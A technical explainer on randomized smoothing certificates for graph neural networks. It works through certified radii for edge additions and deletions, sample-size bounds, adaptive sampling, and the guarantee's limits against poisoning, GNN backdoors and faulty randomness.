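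These formulas do not depend on the size of the graph or on which edges change. One calculation therefore covers every attack with the same numbers of additions and deletions, and nodes with the same vote counts get the same result.

Lee and colleagues had sorted the noisy graphs more finely, by their distance from the clean input and their distance from the attacked one. With *d* entries, this gives up to (*d* + 1)² regions, or about 16 trillion for the 3.9 million entries of Cora-ML. Four edge changes require only five regions. Wang and colleagues group graphs by the difference between the two distances, which gives 2*d* + 1 regions. For *r* changes, that difference can only be *r*, *r* − 2, ..., −*r*, so only *r* + 1 of their regions contain any graphs.

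With the finer partition, Lee and colleagues needed about four days to compute one ImageNet threshold for each noise level and radius, although they could reuse it for every image. Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certified accuracies with a calculation that took 2.5 milliseconds.

### Filling the regions

For given numbers of additions and deletions, with *p+* + *p−* below 1 and both above 0, the algorithm is short:

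1. Start with *q* = 0, a remaining budget of *L* and a guaranteed probability of 0.
2. Compute the region's probability on the clean graph and its ratio *η*(*q*).
3. If the region fits into the remaining budget, subtract its clean probability from the budget, add its attacked probability to the guarantee, and go on to the next *q*.
4. If it doesn't fit, add the remaining budget divided by *η*(*q*) to the guarantee and stop.
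5. Under the two-class rule, certify the node if the guarantee exceeds one half.

To find the radius, the operator repeats this for increasingly large attacks until step 5 fails. The operator only needs to check attacks that use the whole budget, because smaller ones can't do more damage.

The table shows the calculation for four edge changes under uniform noise of 0.3, with *L* = 0.95 for "fake".

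| Changed entries that differ from the clean graph | Clean copies | Attacked copies | Ratio | "Fake" votes placed, clean | "Fake" votes left, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.01% | 0.81% | 29.6 | 24.01% | 0.81% |
| 1 | 41.16% | 7.56% | 5.4 | 41.16% | 7.56% |
| 2 | 26.46% | 26.46% | 1 | 26.46% | 26.46% |
| 3 | 7.56% | 41.16% | 0.18 | 3.37% | 18.35% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 24.01% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
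| Total | 100% | 100% | | 95.00% | 53.18% |

After four edge changes, "fake" keeps at least 53% of the votes, so the smoothed prediction does not change. Five changes could reduce its share to 43%, so the certified radius is 4. Pairing clean copies with attacked ones would certify at most two changes, because three changes leave 57% of the copies without an identical partner, even under the best possible pairing.

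Lee and colleagues run the calculation in reverse. For each radius, they compute the probability at which the guarantee is exactly one half, and then they only have to compare each input's lower bound with that threshold. Under uniform noise of 0.3, the top class needs a probability above 0.786 to withstand one edge change, compared with 0.9 under the pairing argument. It needs more than 0.900 for two changes, 0.906 for three, 0.944 for four and 0.971 for five.

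Lee and colleagues warn that ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even on logarithms, can produce rounding errors of unknown size, which would undermine the proof. They compute with large integers instead, and Bojchevski and colleagues use a library for high-precision arithmetic.

### A second fill for the runner-up

The multi-class rule requires A to stay ahead of the runner-up, B, so we also need to know how high B's probability could rise. Wang and colleagues find this by taking the same regions in the opposite order. They first assign B the graphs with the lowest ratio, which are rare among clean copies and common among attacked ones, and continue until the total clean probability of the assigned graphs reaches B's upper bound, *U*. The node is safe if A's guaranteed probability on the attacked graph is above B's highest possible one.

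In the earlier vote of 650 against 70, with a seventh of the error allowance per bound, *L* is 0.594 and *U* is 0.104. Suppose the noise is uniform at 0.3 and the attacker adds one edge. A's votes could all come from copies without the edge, which make up 70% of clean copies and 30% of attacked ones, so A's share could fall to 0.594 × 3/7 = 0.255. B's votes could all come from copies with the edge, so B's share could rise to 0.104 × 7/3 = 0.243. A would still lead by about one percentage point.

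The two-class rule can't certify this node, because A would keep far less than half of the votes. The pairing argument, which subtracts 40 points from A and adds 40 to B, wouldn't certify it either.

Bojchevski and colleagues give the same double fill in an appendix and use it for their experiments. Wang and colleagues write that this earlier work achieves a tight certificate only for two classes. That is true of the one-half condition in its main text, but they overlook the appendix. Lai and colleagues still use the same regions and two fills in 2026.

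### Noise that only deletes edges

When *p+* = 0, some noisy graphs cannot be produced from one of the two graphs, so the ratio formula would divide by zero. The regions are then simple enough that we can derive the radius by hand.

Suppose the attacker deletes *r* edges. These edges never appear in a copy of the attacked graph, since the noise can't put them back. In copies of the clean graph, all of them are missing with probability *p−*^*r*. That leaves two relevant regions:

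- Copies with at least one of the *r* edges have probability 1 − *p−*^*r* on the clean graph and 0 on the attacked one.
- Copies with none of them have probability *p−*^*r* on the clean graph and 1 on the attacked one.

The worst classifier puts as many A votes as possible in the first region, where the attack destroys them all. Its votes against A, with probability 1 − *L*, then all fall in the second region and take up a share (1 − *L*) / *p−*^*r* of it. After the attack, A keeps

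*ρ* = 1 − (1 − *L*) / *p−*^*r*

of the votes (or none, if this is negative). This exceeds one half exactly when

*p−*^*r* > 2 (1 − *L*)

With *p−* = 0.6 and 1,000 unanimous votes, *L* is 0.9931 under the two-class rule, and the right-hand side is 0.0138. The prediction tolerates 8 deletions but not 9, because 0.6⁸ = 0.0168 is above that value and 0.6⁹ = 0.0101 is below it. If the error allowance must cover seven classes, *L* falls to 0.9912 and the right-hand side rises to 0.0176, which is slightly more than 0.6⁸, so the radius drops to 7.

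The result also follows directly from the votes. About 1.68% of the clean copies lack all eight edges, and at most 0.69% of all clean copies vote against A. Even if every vote against A comes from a copy without the eight edges, A still wins 59% of those copies, which are the only kind left after the attack.

An average node in Cora-ML has about six neighbours, so a radius of 8 covers attacks that remove all its edges. The noise also removes all six edges in 4.7% of copies, and a nearly unanimous vote means that the GNN usually predicts the same class on those copies too. The GNN must therefore be able to classify such a node largely from the node's own features.

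For additions, as we saw earlier, the clean vote limits the damage only on copies from which the noise has deleted all *r* new edges. These make up a share *p−*^*r* of the attacked copies, so A keeps *L* × *p−*^*r* and the condition is

*L* × *p−*^*r* > 1/2

For *L* = 0.9931, one addition leaves A with 0.596 and two leave it with 0.358. The vote therefore withstands only 1 addition, compared with 8 deletions. A larger sample wouldn't help, since two additions would leave A with at most 0.36 even if *L* were 1.

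The second fill gives similar conditions for the multi-class rule. Deletions are safe if *p−*^*r* > 1 − *L* + *U*, and additions are safe if *p−*^*r* > 1 / (1 + *L* − *U*). Both reduce to the two-class conditions when *U* = 1 − *L*. For the divided vote, with bounds of 0.594 and 0.104, the multi-class rule certifies one deletion and no additions, while the two-class rule certifies no deletions or additions.

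### Separate radii for additions and deletions

A node therefore has two radii, one for each kind of change, and they don't simply combine. If the attacker adds *r*ₐ edges and also deletes *r*_d, A keeps

*p−*^*r*ₐ × ( 1 − (1 − *L*) / *p−*^*r*_d )

With *p−* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.9931, the certificate covers 8 deletions alone, but only 6 when combined with one addition. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a single radius for both kinds of change must hold for every possible split between additions and deletions. That radius is 1 here, because an attacker with two changes could make two additions, which the certificate does not cover.

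The operator can shift the balance between tolerated deletions and additions by changing the flip probabilities. Raising *p−* to 0.8 increases the radii to 19 deletions and 3 additions, if the vote stays unanimous when the noise deletes four fifths of the edges. Keeping *p−* at 0.6 and raising *p+* from 0 to 0.01 increases the tolerated additions from 1 to 3 and leaves the deletion radius at 8. The clean vote then includes some copies with the added edges, which limits how the base classifier can behave on such copies. But this noise would give the average node in Cora-ML about 28 false neighbours, so the vote would probably not stay unanimous.

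A very small *p+* avoids that damage but may not improve the guarantee. At *p+* = 0.00002, a single absent edge stays absent in 99.998% of clean copies. With *L* = 0.9931, all the A votes could fall on those copies in the worst case, so the guarantee after one addition is still 0.596. The few copies that contain the edge help only if 1 − *L* is less than *p+*.

### When the graph may already contain the attack

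The low tolerance for added edges looks like a serious weakness for a fake-news detector, since attackers are more likely to add edges than delete them. How much it matters depends on which graph the operator certifies.

So far, the operator has sampled around a clean graph and asked what a future attack could do. In practice, the detector receives a graph that someone may already have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the defender's task as the reverse of the attacker's. The attacker turns the clean graph into the observed one, and the certificate has to cover the changes that would turn it back. If the attacker inserted an edge, the certificate has to cover deleting it.

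Suppose the attacker has added at most 8 edges, and the operator certifies the observed graph against 8 deletions. The clean graph is then one of the graphs that the certificate covers, even though the operator has never seen it and doesn't know which edges are false. The smoothed classifier must give the same label on both graphs, so the added edges didn't change the prediction. (The label may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the attack too.)

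An attack can succeed on the toy post with three suspicious sharers. Before the attack, "fake" gets 78% of the votes if the noise deletes each share with probability 0.6 and an empty post counts as "real". After three accounts with a suspicion score of 0.1 also share the post, "fake" falls to 34% and the smoothed detector returns "real".

But the deletion radius of this "real" label is zero, even with exact probabilities, because 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 is more than 0.6. The operator therefore can't rule out that a single added share produced the label. In general, if an attacker changes the smoothed prediction by adding *r* edges, the observed graph can't have a valid deletion radius of *r* or more, because deleting those edges restores the clean graph, which has a different label.

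A deletion radius on the observed graph thus lets the operator recognise predictions that recent additions can't have caused, provided the operator assumes a limit on how many edges the attacker has already added. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe abstaining on all other predictions as the standard use of a certificate. The attacker can still change a prediction or make it uncertifiable. A guarantee that a post will keep its label whatever edges an attacker adds next requires an addition radius.

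### The argument needs every vote

The Neyman-Pearson argument compares the probability that the base classifier votes for A on one graph with the probability that it does so on another. The argument does not hold if the operator discards some votes and calculates vote shares from the rest.

Besides rewiring noisy graphs, Lai and colleagues propose dropping votes in which the base classifier has low confidence, which makes the remaining votes more consistent. They state a theorem that the usual calculation remains valid for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, object that an attack can change both the number of votes retained and the number of those that go to a given class, so it can affect both parts of the ratio that gives the class's share.

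They tested the method's image version, which uses Gaussian noise. In a group of 128 images, they found 12 cases in which the filtered classifier changed its label inside the radius computed from the retained votes. They propose keeping the filter but dividing by all the votes, including the discarded ones. At a radius of 0.5, this correction reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images counted as certified and correct from 60% to 32%. Ordinary smoothing without a filter reached 39%.

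Graphs have the same problem. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.6, and the GNN confidently votes "fake" whenever a particular share is present. When that share is missing, the GNN is confident in only 1% of those copies, and it votes "real" on them. On the clean graph, 40% of copies produce a retained "fake" vote and 0.6% a retained "real" vote, so "fake" has 98.5% of the retained votes. The deletion formula would certify 6 deletions, but if an attacker deletes that one share, every retained vote is for "real".

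Dividing by all the votes avoids the error. With 0.4 for "fake" and 0.006 for "real", the multi-class condition for one deletion requires 0.6 to exceed 1 − 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.606, so the node gets no certificate. The objection doesn't apply to the rewiring step, which changes how the base classifier votes but doesn't discard any votes.

### What it means for the certificate to be tight

A certificate is tight if no method can prove a larger radius from the same information, here the noise distribution and the bounds on the vote. Wang and colleagues prove this for the multi-class rule with uniform noise. For any attack larger than the radius, they construct a base classifier that fits the bounds but whose smoothed prediction changes or ends in a tie. This classifier votes for A in the regions of the first fill, for B in those of the second, and for the other classes elsewhere. (This requires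 that *L* + *U* not exceed 1 and that the other classes can take up the remaining probability without any of them exceeding *U*.) Certifying a larger radius would require showing that the real base classifier is not like this one.

A real GNN usually isn't the worst-case classifier. In the deletion example with *p−* = 0.6, an attack with nine deletions can succeed only if nearly all of the GNN's few votes against A fall on copies that lack those nine edges. Each attack also has its own worst-case classifier, and a single GNN need not be the worst case for all of them. Tightness therefore doesn't mean that the certified radius is close to the number of changes a real GNN withstands.

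Lee and colleagues measured the gap on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where they could try every change of one or two pixels. They certified that 92.1% of the images keep a correct label under any one-pixel change, while exhaustive search showed that 95.4% do. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. An exhaustive search on Cora would cover trillions of pairs of entries, so nobody knows the corresponding gap for attacks on the whole graph.

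Tightness is still worth having. Bojchevski and colleagues compared their tight certificate on ImageNet with an earlier one that is looser but faster to compute. At a radius of one change, the tight certificate covered 54% of the images and the looser one covered 36%. At a radius of seven, the tight certificate covered 18% and the looser one covered none.

The most promising way to certify more edge changes is to use facts about the base classifier. For a simple kind of decision tree, Lee and colleagues could compute the exact worst-case probability. The general method guaranteed a probability that was lower than this by an average of 0.36 for one change and 0.40 for two, which is often enough to lose the certificate.

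In a GNN, information travels only along edges. If the noise deletes every path from an altered node to the target, that node can't affect the target's vote, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* explains. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) builds a certificate on this fact and proves that it gives stronger guarantees than a method designed for images that treats the GNN as a black box. The advantage grows as the graph becomes sparser. However, the certificate is for altered nodes, so it doesn't directly increase the number of edge changes a vote can withstand. Unlike the black-box method, it also doesn't apply to base classifiers that exchange information in other ways.

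## How many random graphs are needed?

The answer depends on how the votes are divided, and a unanimous vote is the simplest case. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability *p−* and adds none. With *C* classes, a unanimous vote on *n* random graphs gives the top class a lower bound of (*α*/*C*)^(1/*n*), which is about 1 − ln(*C*/*α*)/*n*. Putting this into the condition for tolerating *r* deletions, *p−*^*r* > 2(1 − *L*), gives

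*n* × *p−*^*r* > 2 ln(*C*/*α*)

The left-hand side is the expected number of sampled graphs that lack all *r* edges. With seven classes and *α* = 0.001, the right-hand side is 17.7, so the sample must be large enough to contain about 18 such graphs on average. These graphs are the only clean copies that could also have come from the attacked graph.

Solving for *r* shows how the cap on the radius grows:

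*r* < ln( *n* / (2 ln(*C*/*α*)) ) / ln(1/*p−*)

The number of certified deletions grows logarithmically with the number of sampled graphs. At *p−* = 0.6, certifying one more deletion takes 1.67 times as many graphs, so a tenfold increase adds only 4.5 deletions on average. A unanimous vote certifies 7 deletions with 1,000 graphs, 12 with 10,000 and 21 with a million. Certifying 30 would take about 80 million graphs.

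The vote must also stay unanimous as the sample grows. If the top class has a true probability of 0.9999, a large sample will contain some votes against it, and no sample size can certify more than 16 deletions.

### A divided vote gains even less

When the votes are split, the vote share has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so sampling ten times as many graphs brings the bound only about three times closer to the vote share. The table compares a unanimous vote with one in which the top class gets 83% and one other class gets the rest, again with seven classes, *α* = 0.001 and *p−* = 0.6.

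| Random graphs | Unanimous: bound's distance from 1 | Unanimous: deletions tolerated | 83% vote: bound's distance from 0.83 | 83% vote: deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0088 | 7 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00088 | 12 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.000089 | 16 | 0.0043 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000089 | 21 | 0.0014 | 2 |

Certifying a prediction against two deletions requires a lower bound above 0.82. A node with a true probability of 0.83 needs about 19,000 graphs for its lower bound to exceed 0.82 in half of all runs. A node with a true probability of 0.821 is a tenth as far above the threshold, so it needs a hundred times as many graphs, or about 1.9 million. Three deletions require a lower bound above 0.892, and no sample size is enough for either node because both true probabilities are below that.

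Such a node needs a better base classifier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) make this point for images in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. An ensemble can raise the true probability, while more samples only estimate it more closely. They average the scores of several networks before each vote, which partly cancels the networks' individual reactions to the noise. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. Each vote then takes several model runs, although the method can skip the remaining networks when the first few agree.

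### A stricter error allowance is cheap

The error allowance *α* appears in these formulas only inside a logarithm. Cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of sampled graphs that must lack the *r* edges from 17.7 to 31.5. Drawing 1.8 times as many graphs makes up for this. If the sample size stays at 1,000, 10,000 or a million graphs, the cap falls by one deletion.

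The number of classes matters just as little. On ImageNet, a Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 classes puts ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 into the formula. The grouping method from *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* might reduce the 1,000 bounds to four, which gives ln(4,000) = 8.3. This 250-fold reduction in bounds would let a unanimous vote reach the same ceiling with only 40% fewer samples.

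### What published certificates spend

Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 graphs per node, and Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million for the whole graph, at *α* = 0.01. The second group took less than 25 minutes to certify every test node in Cora-ML with a GCN, or about 0.54 seconds per node. They spent most of this time estimating the class probabilities rather than computing radii.

Certifying one node would take nearly as long as certifying all of them, because they share the same random graphs. A million runs take 25 minutes, or about 1.5 milliseconds each, so 10,000 graphs would take 15 seconds. Using a million graphs instead of 10,000 would raise the cap for a unanimous node from 12 deletions to 21 under the deletion noise above, but it would take a hundred times longer. The runs are independent, so several machines can share them, but Bojchevski and colleagues list the large sample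 as a limitation of their method.

Many of these runs are unnecessary if the operator only wants to know whether a node tolerates a given number of changes. Voráček gives the example of testing whether a probability exceeds 0.4 when its true value is 0.5. With 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong answer is already about two in a billion, but researchers working with images usually draw 100,000.

### Why not draw more graphs when the bound falls short?

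The error allowance of an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound covers one bound at a sample size fixed in advance. Computing the bound from 1,000 graphs and then sampling more only if it is slightly too low therefore breaks the guarantee.

Suppose a node's true probability is exactly 0.7, just short of what one deletion requires at *p−* = 0.6. A bound computed once at *α* = 0.001 wrongly certifies the node in at most 0.1% of runs. If the operator computes the bound after 1,000 graphs and, if that fails, again after 2,000 graphs in total, the chance of wrongly certifying the node rises to about 0.18%. An operator who checks after every graph, without a limit, is certain to certify the node eventually, because random fluctuations will at some point push the vote share far enough above 0.7.

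The operator can safely use a small pilot batch to choose the sample size, provided the bound uses only new votes. The operator can also plan to check the votes at several sample sizes and divide *α* among the checks. Horváth and colleagues do this for a radius chosen beforehand. According to Voráček, their method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn, with a quarter of *α* for each attempt, and stops when one succeeds. Horváth and colleagues report needing up to 55 times fewer samples than with a fixed sample size.

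Voráček objects that this method always abstains on hard cases, and that dividing the allowance evenly makes it perform worse at small sample sizes.

### Looking after 1, 2, 4, 8 graphs

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − *α*, all of these intervals contain the true probability. The operator can therefore check the interval at any time and stop sampling for any reason.

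Voráček's first construction uses Clopper-Pearson bounds on a doubling schedule:

1. Compute new bounds only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … graphs.
2. At the *j*-th look, give each bound an allowance of *α*/(*j*(*j* + 1)), which is *α*/2 at the first look, *α*/6 at the second and *α*/12 at the third.
3. Keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far.
4. Stop when the lower bound is above the required probability (and certify the node) or the upper bound is below it (and give up).

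The allowances for the lower bounds add up to at most *α* however long the sampling goes on, because 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) equals 1/*j* − 1/(*j* + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. By the union bound, the probability that the lower bound fails at any look is therefore at most *α*. The upper bounds need a separate allowance, which can be looser because their failure only makes the operator give up on a node that qualified.

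Computing new bounds after every graph would divide the allowance among far more looks and widen the intervals. With doubling, a million graphs require only 20 looks. The last interval remains valid between looks, and the next look comes by the time the total number of graphs has doubled.

Under the two-class rule, a node tolerates 7 deletions at *p−* = 0.6 if its probability is above 0.986. With *α* = 0.001, a unanimous vote shows that it does at the eleventh look, after 1,024 graphs, when the lower bound is 0.9886. A node with a true probability of 0.83 is usually ruled out by the seventh look, after 64 graphs. A fixed plan of a million graphs would have used all of them for each node.

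The flexibility weakens the certificate. At the eleventh look, the lower bound is allowed an error probability of only *α*/132, so 1,024 unanimous votes certify 7 deletions. A single planned look at the same votes would have certified 8.

### Betting against every probability

Voráček's second construction tests each candidate probability *p* with an imaginary betting game. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether the next random graph produces a vote for the top class. A winning bet on "yes" returns 1/*p* times the stake, and a winning bet on "no" returns 1/(1 − *p*) times the stake. If *p* is the true probability, the game is fair, so no strategy makes money on average.

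The gambler divides the whole wealth between the two outcomes before each vote. If *H* of the first *t* votes went to the top class, the share on "yes" is

*q* = (*H* + 1/2) / (*t* + 1)

A vote for the top class then multiplies the wealth by *q*/*p*, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The added half keeps some money on both outcomes, so no single vote can bankrupt the gambler.

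By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth in a fair game *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.001, we can therefore exclude *p* as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000. This guarantee holds whenever we stop sampling, so we don't need to divide *α* among repeated checks.

For example, suppose every vote goes to the top class and we want to exclude *p* = 0.5. The shares bet on "yes" for the first four votes are 0.5, 0.75, 0.833 and 0.875, so these votes multiply the wealth by 1, 1.5, 1.67 and 1.75, or 4.4 in total. The wealth is 660 after 12 votes and 1,270 after 13, when it is first large enough to exclude 0.5. An ordinary bound with a sample size fixed in advance would need 10 unanimous votes.

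The stakes don't depend on *p*, so we can use one record of bets for all the games, even though there are infinitely many values of *p*. Voráček also proves that the probabilities not yet excluded always form an interval, whose ends a computer can find by binary search.

The doubling schedule is better in theory for very long runs. Its interval's width shrinks like √((ln(1/*α*) + ln ln *t*)/*t*), and Voráček shows that this rate is the best possible. The betting interval has ln *t* in place of ln ln *t*, but it often does slightly better at practical sample sizes.

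### How much does adaptive sampling save?

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The table gives the average number of samples each method needed to decide whether an image was certifiable at a given radius.

| Radius (distance between images) | Staged method of Horváth and colleagues | Doubling schedule | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
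| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

In a second test, sampling continued until the interval was narrower than a given width. The doubling schedule needed 49,198 samples for a width of 0.02 and 197,628 for 0.01. Halving the width took about four times as many samples, as the square-root rule predicts. The staged method needed 768,560 samples for a width of 0.01.

Lin and colleagues later measured 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with betting and 9.8 seconds with 100,000 fixed samples. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was almost the same, at 40.9% with betting and 41.4% with fixed samples.

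The estimation step is the same for graphs as for images, since both constructions require only a series of independent votes with the same probability. However, adaptive sampling may save less computation on graphs. Each image has its own noisy copies, so sampling can stop as soon as that image is settled. When the noise covers a whole graph, each run of the GNN provides a vote for every node, and the operator has to continue until the last node of interest is settled. Among 2,810 nodes, a few will probably lie so close to the threshold that they reach the operator's maximum number of samples. Adaptive sampling should help most when the operator certifies only a handful of nodes, or uses the noise of Wang and colleagues, which gives each node its own random graphs.

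It also works best for a fixed question. An operator who wants the largest radius for a node whose votes are unanimous has no natural point to stop, because each further matching vote raises the bound.

### A gain that passes the ceiling

The ceiling for a unanimous vote is a useful check on methods that claim large radii from few samples. If the top class's true probability *p* is too low for the claimed radius, that class will still win all *n* votes in a fraction *p*ⁿ of runs. Any method that certifies the radius after a unanimous vote is wrong in those runs, so *p*ⁿ must not exceed *α*. For deletion noise of 0.6 and *α* = 0.001, certifying 10 deletions requires at least 2,300 graphs, whatever formula the operator uses.

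Liang's method directly estimates the top class's lead over the runner-up, and it appears to fail this check. For Gaussian noise, the radius is proportional to a margin, Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On CIFAR-10, Liang reports a certified accuracy of 53.8% at margins of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, while separate Clopper-Pearson bounds give a certified accuracy of zero at these margins.

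The standard method's drop to zero between 2.5 and 3.0 is consistent with a sample of 100 random graphs, the size used in several of Liang's experiments, and *α* = 0.001. With these values, a unanimous vote gives a margin of 2.9 if two bounds split *α*, and 3.0 if one bound uses all of it. With only two classes, a margin of 4.5 requires a top-class probability of 0.988. A class with a probability just below that wins all 100 votes in 29% of runs, so a margin of 4.5 certified from 100 unanimous votes would be wrong far more often than the 0.1% allowed. Certifying that margin takes at least 562 unanimous votes.

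The flat curve is another warning sign, because a valid curve has to fall to zero at the ceiling. It is possibly flat because Liang's algorithm starts from the observed margin, which is infinite when one class gets every vote. The gains at smaller margins don't have this problem but are modest. Certified accuracy rises from 77.4% to 78.0% at a margin of 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5.

### Replacing the votes with a formula

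Adaptive methods still run the base model on noisy inputs for every prediction. *RRISE* (2026) points this out and proposes a surrogate estimate of the radius instead. Lin and colleagues also replace the noisy runs, but with an analytic approximation. They run the network once on the clean image and use its derivatives to estimate how noise would spread the class scores. They then approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. They draw 100,000 samples from it and apply a Clopper-Pearson bound to them.

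Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes much less computation than running a network. The time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7, and one model ran 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer.

But the bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes, which can be large. For networks trained without noise, using 100,000 real votes per image certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images as correct at radius zero and 0.8% at radius 0.5, while the approximation gave 85.4% and 81.1%. Sampling error can't explain such a large gap with that many votes, so the higher figures can't be valid certified accuracies for the smoothed classifier *g*.

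The approximation assumes that the noise is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly. In this test, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the image's 3,072 values, so its typical length was about 28. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from switching to the Dirichlet distribution, but their theorem assumes the linear approximation. The assumption is even less plausible for graphs, because each edge is either present or deleted, so noise can't change an edge only slightly.

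### Certifying by proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues give up part of the guarantee in exchange for speed. Their proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and accepts the prediction if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled inputs and measure how often the proxy would accept inputs that the certificate rejects. They also correct for possible attacks on future inputs.

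On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images using 2,000 model runs per image. The proxy approved 56% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. At a radius of 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 55% and the proxy approved 29%. The operator can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72% of the images but raised the average to 829 runs per image.

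The proxy's guarantee, however, holds only on average over inputs. At most 5% of future inputs should receive approval after an attack has changed their prediction, but the rate can be higher within a particular class. An operator who needs a guarantee for one particular post can't use the proxy.

The experiments covered images and text. The method requires clean inputs to set the threshold, but on a single graph these would be nodes connected to the ones under attack, so the attacker might alter them too. The saving would also be smaller, since a million runs of a GCN already provide votes for all the nodes of Cora-ML in under 25 minutes.

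## What exactly is guaranteed, for one node and for all nodes together?

Take a trained base classifier and a graph *s*, and only then draw the noise. With probability at least 1 − *α* over the draws, the procedure either abstains or returns a class A and a radius *R* for which

*g*(*s* ⊕ *δ*) = A for every attack *δ* that changes at most *R* entries

Cohen and colleagues prove this for images, and the same reasoning applies to graphs. The bounds on the class probabilities hold in at least 1 − *α* of runs, and whenever they hold, the radius is guaranteed.

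The probability is over the sampled votes, not over possible attacks. If the bounds hold, no attack within the radius can succeed, even if the attacker has read the certificate and studied the GNN.

The error allowance *α* also limits how often the procedure issues an unjustified certificate, not how likely an issued certificate is to be unjustified. Suppose 1,000 nodes have probabilities just below the one needed for a radius of 3, and one node has a probability far above it. At *α* = 0.001, we would expect about one unjustified certificate and one justified one, so around half of the certificates with this radius could be unjustified.

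### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified label can be wrong. If *g* calls a fake post real, a large radius only means that the mistake is stable.

The guarantee is also about the ideal classifier *g*, while an operator who receives an attacked graph has to sample again. The new vote may abstain, and an attacker can sometimes force it to. We can still limit the chance that it returns a different class. That requires either a false certificate or an error in the new vote, so if both procedures use an allowance of *α*, the chance is at most 2*α*. (The attacker must choose the graph before the operator draws the new noise.)

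The certificate assumes a fixed base classifier. In node classification, the training nodes usually belong to the same graph as the nodes to be classified, so an attacker who adds edges before training also changes the GNN. The certificate still holds for the GNN that was trained, but training on the clean graph would have produced a different one. The earlier argument that a deletion radius on the observed graph also covers the clean graph therefore works only if the attacker added the false edges after training. Ruling out the effects of poisoning requires a proof that also covers training.

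Planted backdoors are a special case of poisoning. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, attacked GNNs that label whole graphs. They attached a small random subgraph, the trigger, to 5% of the training graphs from each class except the target class, and gave these graphs the target label. The trained GNN behaved almost normally except on graphs with the trigger.

A majority vote over 100 noisy copies of each graph did not remove the backdoor. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, over 90% of the triggered graphs still got the attacker's label, even with enough noise to cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 60%. Khan and colleagues present this as evidence that the backdoor withstands a certified defence, but they computed no certificates, and their noise changed only the node features, leaving the trigger's edges intact. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the wrong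 label can even have a large certified radius if a backdoored GNN predicts the attacker's class on nearly every noisy copy.

A certificate for the graph without the trigger wouldn't help either. On graphs made from CIFAR-10 images, a trigger had about 24 nodes and 220 edges, far more than the radii in our examples. The trigger also adds new nodes, while the structure vector contains only pairs of existing nodes. For the same reason, an edge certificate for a fake-news detector doesn't cover accounts that an attacker registers later.

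### Can the operator trust the random numbers?

The proof assumes that the draws are independent and that the noise has the stated flip probabilities. Two papers test assumptions of this kind, both on images with Gaussian noise.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the default random number generator in Python's widely used NumPy library. Their most damaging change made every noise value positive. Among the CIFAR-10 images that kept the same predicted class, the certified radius more than doubled for 18%, and the largest increase was 81-fold. More than half of the radii shrank or grew by less than 10%. The standard test suite from NIST, the US standards institute, did not catch the attacks when run with its default settings.

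Overstating the certified radius matters because attacks are more likely to succeed beyond the true radius. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice that radius.

A similar failure is possible for graphs. Suppose the operator believes that the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.6, but a faulty generator deletes only 30% of them. The noisy graphs are then closer to the original, so a unanimous vote is easier to get. After 1,000 unanimous votes, the two-class rule with *α* = 0.001 would give a radius of 8 deletions, when the votes justify only 3. This fault is easy to detect by counting the deleted edges. A thousand noisy copies of Cora-ML involve about eight million decisions to keep or delete an edge, so the share deleted should match 0.6 to about three decimal places. Faults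 that leave the average unchanged but make the draws depend on each other would be harder to detect.

Rounding can make a certificate wrong even when the random number generator works correctly. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier for a single number that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. Noisy copies of 210/255 always pass this test because of how they were rounded, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although 0 is about 0.8 away and gets the other label.

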